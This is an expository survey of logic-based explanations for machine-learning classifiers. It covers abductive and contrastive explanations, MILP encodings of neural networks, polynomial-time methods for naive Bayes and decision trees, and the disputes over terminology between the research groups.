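Guaranteeing {W, G} requires a different algorithm. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, 2016) presented one for finding the set of hypotheses with the lowest total weight that accounts for an observation, and the 2019 paper adapts it to classifiers. The algorithm proposes a very small set of features and uses the solver to look for a counterexample, an input that agrees with the instance on those features but gets another class. By the hitting-set duality, every explanation must contain at least one of the features that differ in the counterexample. The algorithm records these differing features as a set, and its next proposal is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from every set recorded so far.

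For the same applicant, a run could look like this:

| Proposal | Rejected applicant the solver finds | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing fixed | one with none of the features | {W, F, E, G} |
| {W} | one with only W and E | {F, G} |
| {G} | one with only E and G | {W, F} |
| {F} | one with only F and E | {W, G} |
| {W, G} | none | – |

After the fourth counterexample, no single feature is in all the recorded sets, so every explanation must have at least two features. {W, G} has two and is sufficient, so it is a smallest explanation. The algorithm needs only enough counterexamples to rule out anything shorter, not the full list of contrastive explanations.

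The number of counterexamples can still grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) later studied neural networks of the kind Ignatiev and colleagues used, with yes/no features. They showed that checking whether a set of features is an explanation is among the hardest problems in coNP, and that finding a smallest explanation is among the hardest at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Both problems have fast algorithms for networks with no hidden layer.

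### A neural network as constraints

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). It adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A MILP solver accepts linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, so the total can be written directly, but the cut-off at zero needs a workaround.

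Ignatiev and colleagues took the trick from Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*. It splits the total into a positive part y, which is the unit's output, and a negative part s:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

This alone does not determine the output. A total of −2 can be 0 − 2, which is right, but also 3 − 5. The encoding therefore adds a switch z, which is either 0 or 1, and two conditions:

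- if z = 1, then y ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

One of the two parts must now be zero, so only the correct split remains. The example in the 2019 paper is a block of two units with two inputs:

2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = y₁ − s₁

x₁ + x₂ + 1 = y₂ − s₂

For the input (1, 3), the totals are 2 − 3 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the outputs should be 0 and 5.

| Unit | Total | z | y | s | With the switch the other way |
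|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | s₁ = 0 and y₁ = −2, but y₁ cannot be negative |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | y₂ = 0 and s₂ = −5, but s₂ cannot be negative |

The constraints leave exactly one solution, and it matches what the network computes.

In a larger network, the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities, but the encoding can leave this step out because it does not change which score is highest. The encoding must also require the prediction to change, and *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025) shows how to write this constraint. Each of the other classes gets a switch that, when on, forces its score to be at least as high as the predicted class's, so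 a tie counts as a change of prediction. At least one switch must be on.

Suppose the two outputs of the block are the scores for two classes, and both inputs can range from 0 to 5. At (1, 3), class 1 scores 0 and class 2 scores 5. If we free x₁ and keep x₂ at 3, class 1 can tie only if x₁ is at least 8, which is out of range, so x₁ stays free. If we then free x₂, the input (5, 0) gives class 1 a score of 9 against 6, so we have to fix x₂ again, and the explanation is "x₂ = 3". If we try to free x₂ first, the explanation is "x₁ = 1".

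If the inputs can instead range from 0 to 10, "x₂ = 3" no longer guarantees the prediction, because the input (10, 3) gives class 1 a score of 16 against 14. The only explanation left is "x₁ = 1", although the network and the instance haven't changed. What counts as an explanation therefore depends partly on the ranges chosen for the features, even if no real input comes near the limits.

### Twelve datasets

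Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets with 9 to 32 features and at most 691 instances each. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units and an accuracy of at least 92 per cent. They allowed half an hour per dataset to explain every instance on a laptop. They compared the MILP solver CPLEX with Yices2, the best of four SMT solvers they had tried. CPLEX was more reliable and found abductive explanations for all twelve datasets, in less than a second on average. The table gives CPLEX's results for five of the datasets.

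| Dataset | Features | Average size, deletion algorithm | Average time | Average size, smallest explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 s | 7.89 | 5.14 s |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.15 s | 7.68 | 0.29 s |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 s | not finished | – |

Across the twelve datasets, explanations from the deletion algorithm contained 60.5 per cent of the features on average. Smallest explanations averaged 52.6 per cent, but only over nine datasets, because the algorithm that computes them ran out of time on the other three. On the same nine datasets, the deletion algorithm averaged about 58 per cent, so the smallest explanations were shorter by only five or six percentage points. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that this advantage was questionable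 given the extra time needed.

They also considered 60.5 per cent a reasonable reduction that may help people interpret a prediction. That is plausible for the voting data, where four or five votes out of sixteen are usually enough, but less so for backache, where a reader faces nineteen conditions. In nine of the twelve datasets, at least one instance had no feature that the algorithm could remove, so its explanation was the whole instance.

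Ignatiev and colleagues used the same congressional voting data as Shih and colleagues, so they compared results. They trained four neural networks and explained the prediction for the same Republican congressman. Their explanations contained three to five votes, while the shortest explanation of the naive Bayes classifier contained nine. They called this result impressive and suggested that neural networks may generalise better or allow more "aggressive" interpretation. In their summary, they went further and presented the result as a sign that their approach gives smaller explanations than the state of the art.

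The comparison does not support that. Both methods are exact, so on the same classifier they would have the same explanations to choose from, including the same shortest ones. The difference in length comes from the classifiers. A network that relies on a few votes has short explanations, and a classifier that answers "Republican" for everyone has an empty one. The votes that explained the prediction varied even among the four networks, which differed only in the randomness of their training.

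### Digit images and the order of the pixels

Images were much harder to explain. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 features. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX took 52.86 seconds per explanation on average, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 questions. None of the SMT solvers produced an explanation within an hour, and no solver found a smallest one. The explanations kept 63.92 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 500.

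The pictures of these explanations show how much they depend on the order in which the algorithm goes through the pixels. When it went from the top left to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom, because the first pixels are the easiest to free while all the others are still fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that such a picture gives a user no reasonable hint of why the network classified the image as a 1 or a 3. They therefore tried two other orders. One started with the pixels far from the centre, and the other started with the dark pixels, so that the light strokes of the digit were more likely to remain.

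The researchers found the resulting pictures easier to interpret, but all three kinds are equally correct. When the digit stands out, it does so partly because they chose to try the other pixels first, so the picture is weak evidence that the network relies on the digit's shape. Even with the better orders, the explanations for a 1 did not follow its outline exactly. The strokes of a 1 often lie inside the area that a 3 would cover, so some pixels outside the 1 have to stay fixed to rule out a 3.

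### Why larger networks are slow

Each hidden unit adds an on/off switch, so 20 units have about a million combinations of settings and 70 have about 10²¹. A solver avoids checking them one by one by calculating limits on each unit's total. If a unit's total can only be positive, for example, its switch has only one possible setting.

Tight limits let the solver finish many more problems in the same time. Fischetti and Jo used their encoding to look for the smallest change to an image that makes a network classify it as a different digit. For a network with 70 hidden units, CPLEX solved 7 per cent of these problems within five minutes, and 67 per cent when they had computed tight limits beforehand.

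In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea inside the deletion algorithm. Each time the algorithm frees a feature, their program first computes a range of possible values for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the feature can stay free and the program doesn't need to call the solver.

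In the two-unit block with inputs from 0 to 5, this works for x₂ because the score ranges don't overlap. With x₁ fixed at 1, the score of class 1 lies between 0 and 1 and that of class 2 between 2 and 7. It fails for x₁. With x₂ fixed at 3, the ranges are 0 to 6 and 4 to 9, which overlap because the calculation ignores that both scores depend on the same x₁. The program then has to call the solver, but it supplies the narrower ranges, which fix some of the switches.

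The two methods give the same explanations. The new method cut the total time from 3,505 to 376 seconds for 180 small digit images and the largest network Gomes and colleagues tried on them. It cut the time from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image, for 20 MNIST images and a network with six layers of eight units. It was slower on the simplest networks. The solver took only 0.13 of the 2,513 seconds, so almost all the rest must go into computing ranges and rewriting constraints, which better programming might speed up.

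Changing the encoding has helped less. Carvalho and colleagues tried one that drops the negative part s and uses the limits on each total instead. On the same twelve datasets, with two layers of 20 units, it took up to 18 per cent less time to set up, but computing the explanations took about as long as before.

Marques-Silva wrote in 2022 that the method scales to "a few tens of neurons", and the largest networks that Gomes and colleagues tested have about a hundred. Researchers who explain much larger networks usually guarantee the prediction only for inputs close to the instance being explained.

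## How the two approaches became one field

Ignatiev and colleagues already knew of UCLA's summer 2018 paper when they posted their own that November. They called the UCLA paper "a first step towards computing explanations with guarantees of quality" but objected to its use of compilation. Their definition started from logical abduction and led to the same explanations.

### The same explanations from two definitions

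Shih and colleagues define a PI-explanation as a partial instance z, that is, a set of values for some of the features. Ignatiev and colleagues treat the model as a theory F, the instance's feature values as hypotheses H and the prediction as an observation E, and look for a set S of hypotheses that accounts for E. The conditions match almost line by line:

| Requirement | PI-explanation z of instance x | Abductive explanation S |
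|---|---|---|
| It uses only the instance's values | z ⊆ x | S ⊆ H |
| It does not contradict the model | – | F ∧ S is consistent |
| It guarantees the prediction | f(x*) = f(x) for every x* ⊇ z | F ∧ S ⊨ E |
| It has nothing to spare | no smaller part of z qualifies | no smaller subset of S qualifies |

Only the second requirement is missing on the left, and it makes no difference, because the instance's own values always meet it.

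Ignatiev and colleagues also made the link to prime implicants. "F ∧ S ⊨ E" means the same as "S ⊨ (F → E)", so a minimal S is a prime implicant of "F → E" that matches the instance. They describe this link as well known and cite Pierre Marquis's 1991 work. They also used that work's extension of prime implicants to first-order logic, which they needed for real-valued features.

When a feature has more than two values, an abductive explanation may not be a prime implicant. In Darwiche's tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI*, a medical classifier answers "yes" for Lara, a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Diabetes and blood type A together guarantee the answer, and neither is enough alone, so they form an abductive explanation. But the weaker condition "diabetes and blood type A or B" also guarantees the answer, so "diabetes and blood type A" is not prime in a logic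 that lets a condition include several values of a feature. The two definitions coincide as long as every condition gives a feature exactly one value, as both groups required.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls the two views equivalent but prefers abduction as the more general framework, because it also covers non-Boolean classifiers and models that predict numbers. This advantage looks small, because Shih and colleagues had already noted that their definition extends directly to features with many values. For models that predict numbers, Marques-Silva first turns the output into a yes/no question about whether it stays within a chosen distance of the original output, and one can look for the prime implicants of that question too.

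### Competing names and a second kind of explanation

Researchers at UCLA introduced the definition first, by a few months. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth, also at UCLA, replaced the name "PI-explanation" with "sufficient reason". That December, Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the names and explained that, by the definition of a prime implicant, abductive explanations are sufficient reasons. They kept "abductive" to distinguish these explanations from a second kind they were introducing.

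The second kind was the contrastive explanation, and the same paper proved the hitting-set duality. Marques-Silva usually cites the conference version, *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*. The word "contrastive" comes from Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social-science research on explanation. Miller asks why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, whereas the formal definition accepts a change to any other class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) acknowledge in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* that their definition is less strict and point out that fixing the other class would give Miller's version.

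In his tutorial, Darwiche credits the 2020 paper with the first formal definition of these sets, which he calls necessary reasons. Darwiche and Ji treat them as prime implicates, while Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that contrastive explanations "are not prime implicates". Both are right, because they refer to different formulas. For the university applicant with only work experience and good grades, work experience alone is a contrastive explanation, since the university would reject her without it. "W" is a prime implicate of the complete reason for her admission, "W and G", but it is not an implicate of the admissions rule, because other applicants get in without work experience.

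An author's choice of term once showed which group they were close to. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) builds on the UCLA definition and uses the UCLA term, "sufficient reason". In *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), De Colnet and Marquis, who work in Lens, France, also chose that term, to avoid confusion with an older meaning of "abductive explanation". Yet in the same year Marquis co-wrote *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*. Outside the field, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of models that stand in for engineering simulations, gives "prime implicant" and "minimally sufficient reasons" as other names for abductive explanations.

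| Name | Origin | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| PI-explanation | Shih and colleagues, 2018 | UCLA, until 2020 |
| Sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth, 2020 | UCLA and part of the work from Lens |
| Abductive explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 | Lisbon, Toulouse, Lleida and Monash; some papers from Lens and Santiago |
| Minimal (or minimally) sufficient reason | variant of "sufficient reason" | mostly authors who are listing synonyms |

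Marques-Silva says that "abductive explanation" has become the more widely used term. He helped to coin it, but the titles of recent papers from Lens and Santiago support his claim.

### Who joined and who paid

The work done in Lisbon, Toulouse and Lleida is largely one line of research that moved with Marques-Silva. In 2018 he and Ignatiev worked at the University of Lisbon, and Narodytska worked at VMware in California. By the end of 2020 Ignatiev was at Monash University in Melbourne and Marques-Silva was in Toulouse, and by 2024 he had moved to Lleida in Catalonia. This group brought its experience with SAT solvers to the research. In Toulouse, Martin Cooper added work on which kinds of model have fast explanation algorithms. At Monash, Peter Stuckey worked with Ignatiev on using MaxSAT solvers to explain tree ensembles.

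Lens had older ties to UCLA. *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, which Marquis and Darwiche wrote in 2002, compares logical forms by the questions a computer can answer quickly on each. In 2021 they published the operation on formulas that now defines the complete reason. The Lens group asked which explanation tasks become easy after compilation, and not all do. De Colnet and Marquis found an efficient way to list all prime implicants of a circuit, for a type of circuit that includes decision diagrams. Listing only those that match a given instance seems to be harder. An algorithm that did this in time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the number of results could also be used to list minimal hitting sets that efficiently, and whether that is possible was a long-standing open problem when they wrote.

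Pablo Barceló and his colleagues in Santiago de Chile came from complexity theory and compared kinds of model by how hard they are to explain. The groups in Jerusalem and Stanford came from neural network verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves as it should. Guy Katz, now in Jerusalem, and Clark Barrett at Stanford had built the verification programs Reluplex and Marabou together. Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Barrett then built VeriX (2023), which uses verification to compute explanations that hold near one input. Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Katz compared the difficulty of explaining one prediction with that of explaining a whole model.

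Separate national sources funded the research. Three US federal funders supported the 2018 work at UCLA, including DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, through its explainable-AI programme. The Lisbon researchers cite DARPA's programme as a sign that the subject mattered, but Portugal's science foundation paid for their work. France funded two research chairs in AI. *Logic-Based Explainability in AI* (Marques-Silva, 2022) presents the work of one, the DeepLever chair at the Toulouse institute ANITI. The other, EXPEKCTATION, supported de Colnet and Marquis. A Spanish government grant funds Marques-Silva's current work in Lleida.

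The groups have mostly met at general AI conferences and through tutorials. Marques-Silva wrote an 80-page course text for the Reasoning Web summer school in 2022, and Darwiche gave his tutorial in 2023 at LICS, a conference on logic in computer science. In 2026 Marques-Silva gave an invited talk at SAT, the main conference on satisfiability solvers, and Ignatiev co-edited the proceedings. Each founder explains the other's terms and then recommends his own method. In his SAT talk, Marques-Silva says that compiling complex models "raises very significant scalability challenges".

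Nobody seems to have counted the field's papers. Stan, in *Symbols and Neurons*, systematically reviews a neighbouring subject, symbolic explanation methods for deep learning between January 2017 and June 2025. The nearest thing to a measure is a list of works on formal explanation in the overview by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
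| Works listed | 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 3 |

The list puts UCLA, Lens, Santiago and the authors' own group under one heading, so by 2022 at least two of the founders saw them as one field. The list is a weak measure of growth because the authors chose the works themselves and wrote or co-wrote about half of them.

### The dispute over the word "abductive"

De Colnet and Marquis illustrate the older meaning with the creatures of Tolkien's Middle-earth. Suppose we know which combinations of attributes exist there and want to know which physical attributes guarantee that a creature is evil. One answer is pointy ears together with skin that is not human-like, because only orcs have both. This problem is an example of classical abduction. No creature is specified, so the search covers every combination of physical attributes. To explain a prediction, by contrast, we start from a given instance and may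 use only its values.

This changes how hard the problem is. If the model is a decision tree or a decision diagram, the deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason quickly, because it can always start from the whole instance, which is already a solution. In classical abduction there may be no solution, because the permitted attributes may not be enough to guarantee the observation. De Colnet and Marquis proved that even for decision trees, no fast algorithm can always tell whether a solution exists, unless P = NP.

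Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) put the objection more bluntly in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. They write that the term abduction "is misused" because abduction, unlike abductive explanations, is not restricted to given inputs. They also object that abductive explanations cover regions with no volume. In the two-unit network with inputs from 0 to 5, for example, the explanation "x₂ = 3" describes a line across a square of possible inputs, and a random input would almost never fall on that line. Their own explanations cover wider regions and can express relations between features.

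Marques-Silva called this a "disconcerting qualm" and replied with an explicit reduction to logical abduction as Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob had defined it in 1995. It extends the logical description of the model with some extra yes/no variables:

- For each feature i, a variable hᵢ is true exactly when the feature has the instance's value.
- A variable o is true exactly when the model predicts the instance's class.

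The hypotheses are h₁ to hₘ, and the observation is o. A set of hypotheses, together with the extended description, entails o exactly when the features it fixes are sufficient for the prediction, so the minimal solutions are the abductive explanations. For the applicant with all four features, h_W and h_G force W and G to be "yes". The university then admits her whatever F and E are, so o is true and {h_W, h_G} is a solution.

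The reduction refutes the charge of misuse, because whoever states a problem in logical abduction chooses the hypotheses and may take them all from one instance. In the founding paper, Ignatiev and colleagues first used a wider set of hypotheses for yes/no features. They included both values of every feature and asked what would explain a class, without fixing an instance. The minimal solutions for "admit" are then {W, G}, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}, regardless of the applicant. Ignatiev and colleagues dropped this version for real-valued features because it would need infinitely many hypotheses.

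The reduction does not answer the objection about volume. A person aged 41.3 learns little from a guarantee that covers only people aged exactly 41.3, whether or not the guarantee counts as abduction. The reduction also does not remove De Colnet and Marquis's reason for avoiding the word "abduction". Explaining a prediction is a special case of abduction in which a solution always exists, so results about how hard abduction is in general do not automatically apply to it.

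## Naive Bayes, decision trees and other models explained in polynomial time

Some models can be explained without a compiled diagram or a solver. Compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, but *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) showed that explaining one of its decisions takes little more than sorting the features. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Polynomial-time algorithms also exist for explaining decision trees and several other kinds of model.

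### Sorting the features of naive Bayes

With logarithms, a naive Bayes classifier adds one number per feature instead of multiplying the odds by a factor, and a threshold of 50 per cent becomes a total of zero. The university applicant with all four features has a total of 5.82. This is her margin, because the university would still admit her if the total fell by that much.

Freeing a feature lowers the total by a fixed amount in the worst case. If her work experience changed from "yes" to "no", its factor would fall from 9.6 to 0.044, which costs 5.38. The cost is 5.57 for good grades, 2.23 for a first application and 1.33 for the entrance exam. Each feature adds its own number whatever the others are, so the worst case for several freed features is the sum of their costs. A set of features can stay free as long as this sum is within the margin:

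| Features freed | Total cost | Features still fixed |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5.38 | F, E, G |
| G | 5.57 | W, F, E |
| F, E | 3.56 | W, G |

Every other pair contains W or G and has a total of at least 6.70, so no feature can be added to any of these three sets. The three sets of features that remain fixed are the applicant's only abductive explanations.

To find a smallest explanation, we free features in order of how much they can reduce the prediction's margin, starting with the smallest reduction. Freeing E can reduce it by 1.33, and freeing E and F together by 3.56. Adding W would bring the total to 8.94, which is more than the margin allows, so the explanation is {W, G}. No other three features can be freed, because any three would give a total of at least 8.94. In general, choosing items of different values under a limit on their total weight is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.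 Here every feature counts the same, so sorting is enough, and the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

Listing all the explanations is also fast. The features that stay fixed must have a combined cost of at least 8.7, which is the sum of all four costs minus the margin. The algorithm goes from the costliest feature to the cheapest and tries fixing each one, then leaving it free:

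- Fixing G and W gives 10.9, which is enough, so {W, G} is an explanation.
- Fixing G but not W requires both F and E. This gives 9.1, so {F, E, G} is an explanation.
- Leaving G free requires all of the others. They give 8.9, so {W, F, E} is an explanation.
- Leaving both G and W free gives at most 3.6, so the algorithm stops.

An explanation found this way contains no redundant features. The last feature fixed adds the least to the sum, and the sum was too low without it. Removing any other feature would lower the sum by at least as much, so it would again be too low.

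The method works for any linear classifier, including those with real-valued features. If a higher value supports the prediction, the worst case is the lowest value in the feature's range. The explanation can then be "age is at least 41.3" instead of "age is 41.3". For linear models, this partly answers the objection that abductive explanations cover regions with no volume.

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets and compared their program with the UCLA group's compiler. The compiler finished 9 within the limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, and one of those took up to 72 minutes. The new program never needed more than 12 seconds to list up to a million explanations for an instance. The comparison puts the compiler at a disadvantage because it accepts only yes/no features, and splitting a many-valued feature into several of these gives it more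 to compile. A diagram is also useful for questions about the whole classifier, such as how many applicants it admits. But sorting is clearly better for explaining single decisions of naive Bayes.

The program found more than 29,000 explanations per instance on average, even though it stopped at a million, so the difficulty for these models is now choosing which explanations to show rather than computing them.

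### Explaining a decision tree by its paths

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch for each answer until it reaches a class. Suppose a tree represents the university's rule by testing W first, then G, F and E where still needed. Five paths end in "reject", and the table shows where each conflicts with two admitted applicants.

| Path to "reject" | Conflicts with the applicant who has all four features | Conflicts with the applicant who lacks only good grades |
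|---|---|---|
| W yes, G no, F no | G, F | F |
| W yes, G no, F yes, E no | G, E | E |
| W no, G no | W, G | W |
| W no, G yes, F no | W, F | W, G, F |
| W no, G yes, F yes, E no | W, E | W, G, E |

To guarantee an admission, we must fix at least one of the conflicting features on every path to "reject". An abductive explanation is therefore a minimal hitting set of the applicant's column. For the applicant with all four features, the column contains the same five pairs as her contrastive explanations, and its minimal hitting sets are her three abductive explanations. For the applicant without good grades, the only abductive explanation is {W, F, E}.

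The usual way to explain a tree's decision is to read out the path. For the second applicant, this gives four conditions: work experience, no good grades, a first application and a passed exam. The condition about her grades is unnecessary and misleading, because it suggests that poor grades helped her get in.

In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for removing such conditions. It is the deletion algorithm again, with a walk through the tree in place of the solver. For the second applicant, it runs as follows:

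| Feature freed | Path to "reject" that opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E | W yes, G no, F yes, E no | fix E again |
| F | W yes, G no, F no | fix F again |
| G | none | G stays free |
| W | W no, G no | fix W again |

Each walk takes time proportional to the size of the tree, and one walk per feature is enough. The algorithm can start from the features on the path or from all the features of the instance. Starting from the path gives a simplified path. For the applicant with all four features, the only possible result is then {W, G}, because her path tests nothing else. Starting from all the features can also give {W, F, E} or {F, E, G}, which include features that her path does not test.

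A tree has at most one contrastive explanation per path, so a program can list them all quickly. There can be far more abductive explanations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, describe a tree with seven yes/no features and an input for which all seven are "yes". The prediction changes if x₇ changes, or if both features change in one of the pairs x₁ and x₂, x₃ and x₄, or x₅ and x₆. Each abductive explanation therefore consists of x₇ and one feature from each pair, which gives eight in total. Each further pair adds only six nodes to the tree but doubles the number of explanations. With twenty pairs, a tree of 123 nodes has more than a million abductive explanations for one decision.

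### Redundant tests in real trees

The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "trees rate an A+" on interpretability. Izza and colleagues disagree, because even the smallest possible tree can have paths much longer than the explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove this with the function

x₁ or x₂ or … or xₙ

Suppose an alarm goes off if any of n sensors is on. A decision tree for this function has to test the sensors one after another, stopping with "alarm" at the first one that is on. When only the last sensor tested is on, the path has n tests, but the explanation has one feature, that sensor. No better way of learning trees can avoid this, because every correct tree for the function is a chain like this one, whatever the order of the tests.

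But such long paths are rare in this example. With thirty sensors, about one input in a billion follows the longest path to "alarm". If all inputs are equally likely, the average path has only about one redundant test.

Trees learned from real data show how much this matters in practice. Izza and colleagues used two learning programs, Interpretable AI, which they limited to six tests per path, and the older ITI. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees contained at least one redundant test, and 46.9 per cent in the ITI trees. The figures vary widely between datasets:

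| Dataset | Redundant paths, Interpretable AI | Share of feature space they cover | Redundant paths, ITI | Share of feature space they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 33% | 25% | 75% | 91% |
| car | 86% | 89% | 65% | 41% |
| mushroom | 80% | 44% | 50% | 31% |
| spect | 60% | 51% | 87% | 98% |
| letter | 1% | 0% | 6% | 7% |

On average, redundant paths cover 20.1 per cent of the feature space in Interpretable AI's trees and 37.7 per cent in ITI's. Izza and colleagues' conclusion that these trees cannot give a succinct explanation for the "vast majority" of instances is therefore true only of some trees, such as ITI's for the adult data. The percentages count every combination of feature values equally, so they may not reflect how many real people or objects receive a redundant explanation. In the shallow trees, a redundant path usually has only one or two unnecessary tests.

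Explanations can leave out more tests when trees are deep. In one ITI tree for thyroid data, a path of 40 tests reduces to an explanation of five or six features. Part of that reduction comes from repeated tests of the same feature with different thresholds. The adult dataset, for instance, has 12 features, but one path in its tree has 16 tests. The explanation for that path has eight features, which should be compared with at most 12 features rather than with 16 tests.

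Removing redundancy from a whole Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to learn the tree. Anyone who presents a path from a decision tree as an explanation could therefore simplify the path first.

### The argument over interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that people can read rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards, partly because such an explanation cannot match the black box on every input. Small decision trees are a standard example of the models she recommends, and her group has developed programs that search for the best small tree.

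Izza and colleagues found redundancy in these trees too. In a tic-tac-toe tree built by OSDT, a program Rudin worked on, six of the eight paths contained redundant tests. On one path, only two of the five tests were needed. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and each had at least one path with redundant tests. They conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable" if interpretability means short explanations. Marques-Silva went further in 2026 and called proposals to replace complex models with interpretable ones "largely discredited".

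The evidence does not support so strong a verdict. A path with redundant tests is still a sufficient set, so it is a correct explanation, though longer than necessary. Rudin's proposal also concerns the whole model, not just one path through it. Someone looking at a tree with eight paths can check what happens when an answer changes, which is impossible with a large neural network. Her objection to inexact explanations does not apply to formal ones, but formal explanations are hard to compute for the complex models she wants to replace. Izza and colleagues suggest that trees deserve to be called interpretable because rigorous explanations for them can be computed efficiently, which would make their algorithm an argument for using trees.

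In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), Rudin and her co-authors accept the result that paths often contain unnecessary tests, and relate this redundancy to the wider problem that different trees can make exactly the same decisions. A tree for "A and B" can test A first or B first. The choice is arbitrary, but it affects which feature looks more important and what happens when a value is missing.

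These duplicates are common. For COMPAS, a dataset about people released from prison and whether police arrested them again, an average of 12,785 trees came close to the best score, but they represented only 2,135 different classifiers. For a dataset about shopping coupons, 666 trees represented 55 different classifiers.

McTavish and colleagues solve the problem by turning a tree into a shortest possible formula of the form "(… and …) or (… and …)", with a second formula for the other class. Trees that make the same decisions get the same pair of formulas, and no condition within a bracket is redundant. For the university, the first formula is the admissions rule itself, which is easier to read than the tree's eight paths. People can still read the model as a whole, as Rudin wants, but without the redundancy that Izza and colleagues criticise.

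The formulas also help with missing values. Suppose nobody knows whether an applicant has work experience, but she has the other three features. If a tree tests W first, we can't follow its path past that test, although the university would admit her either way. In general, the prediction is certain exactly when the known features form a sufficient set. When McTavish and colleagues deleted half of all feature values at random in four datasets, their method could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path.

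Marques-Silva and Ignatiev objected to the way McTavish and colleagues compute the formulas. The Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s, first lists all prime implicants and then selects as few as possible. In the tree with twenty pairs of features, the list would have more than a million entries. The second step may also have several equally good results. For example, there are two shortest formulas for "A, B and C are not all the same":

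- (A and not B) or (B and not C) or (C and not A)
- (B and not A) or (C and not B) or (A and not C)

If the program chose one formula for the first tree and the other for the second, it would wrongly report that the trees differ. McTavish and colleagues prevent this by sorting the input and requiring the program to be deterministic, and their proof is correct under those conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that the software guarantees determinism.

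They also proved that none of these tasks requires the formulas. To handle missing values, it is enough to check whether every path that agrees with the known values ends in the same class. To compare two trees, one can look for a pair of paths, one from each tree, that end in different classes and that the same input could follow. If no such pair exists, the trees are equivalent. This takes polynomial time and does not depend on the choice of formula.

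The new algorithms were orders of magnitude faster on trees that are the worst case for Quine–McCluskey. But the trees that McTavish and colleagues counted have at most three tests per path, so their formulas stay small. The objection matters for large trees but has little bearing on whether small ones are interpretable. A formula also lets people read the whole model, which a yes/no equivalence test does not.

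### Monotone models and their two extremes

In a monotone model, such as the admissions classifier, raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class. Many scoring rules are monotone too, because people would otherwise consider them unfair. Explaining a monotone model requires only the ability to run it.

Suppose a course is graded on exam, homework and project scores, each from 0 to 10. The final mark is the higher of two numbers: the project score, and 0.9 times the exam score plus 0.1 times the homework score. A mark of 9 or more earns an A, a mark from 7 to just under 9 earns a B, and anything lower earns a C. A student who scores 8 on the exam, 6 on the homework and 4 on the project has a mark of 7.8, so her grade is B.

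To test whether a score can be free, we set it and all the other free scores to 0 and run the model, then set them all to 10 and run it again. If both runs give a B, every combination in between also gives a B.

| Score freed | Free scores at 0 | Free scores at 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 7.2, grade B | 8.2, grade B | homework stays free |
| Exam | 4, grade C | 10, grade A | fix the exam again |
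| Project | 7.2, grade B | 10, grade A | fix the project again |

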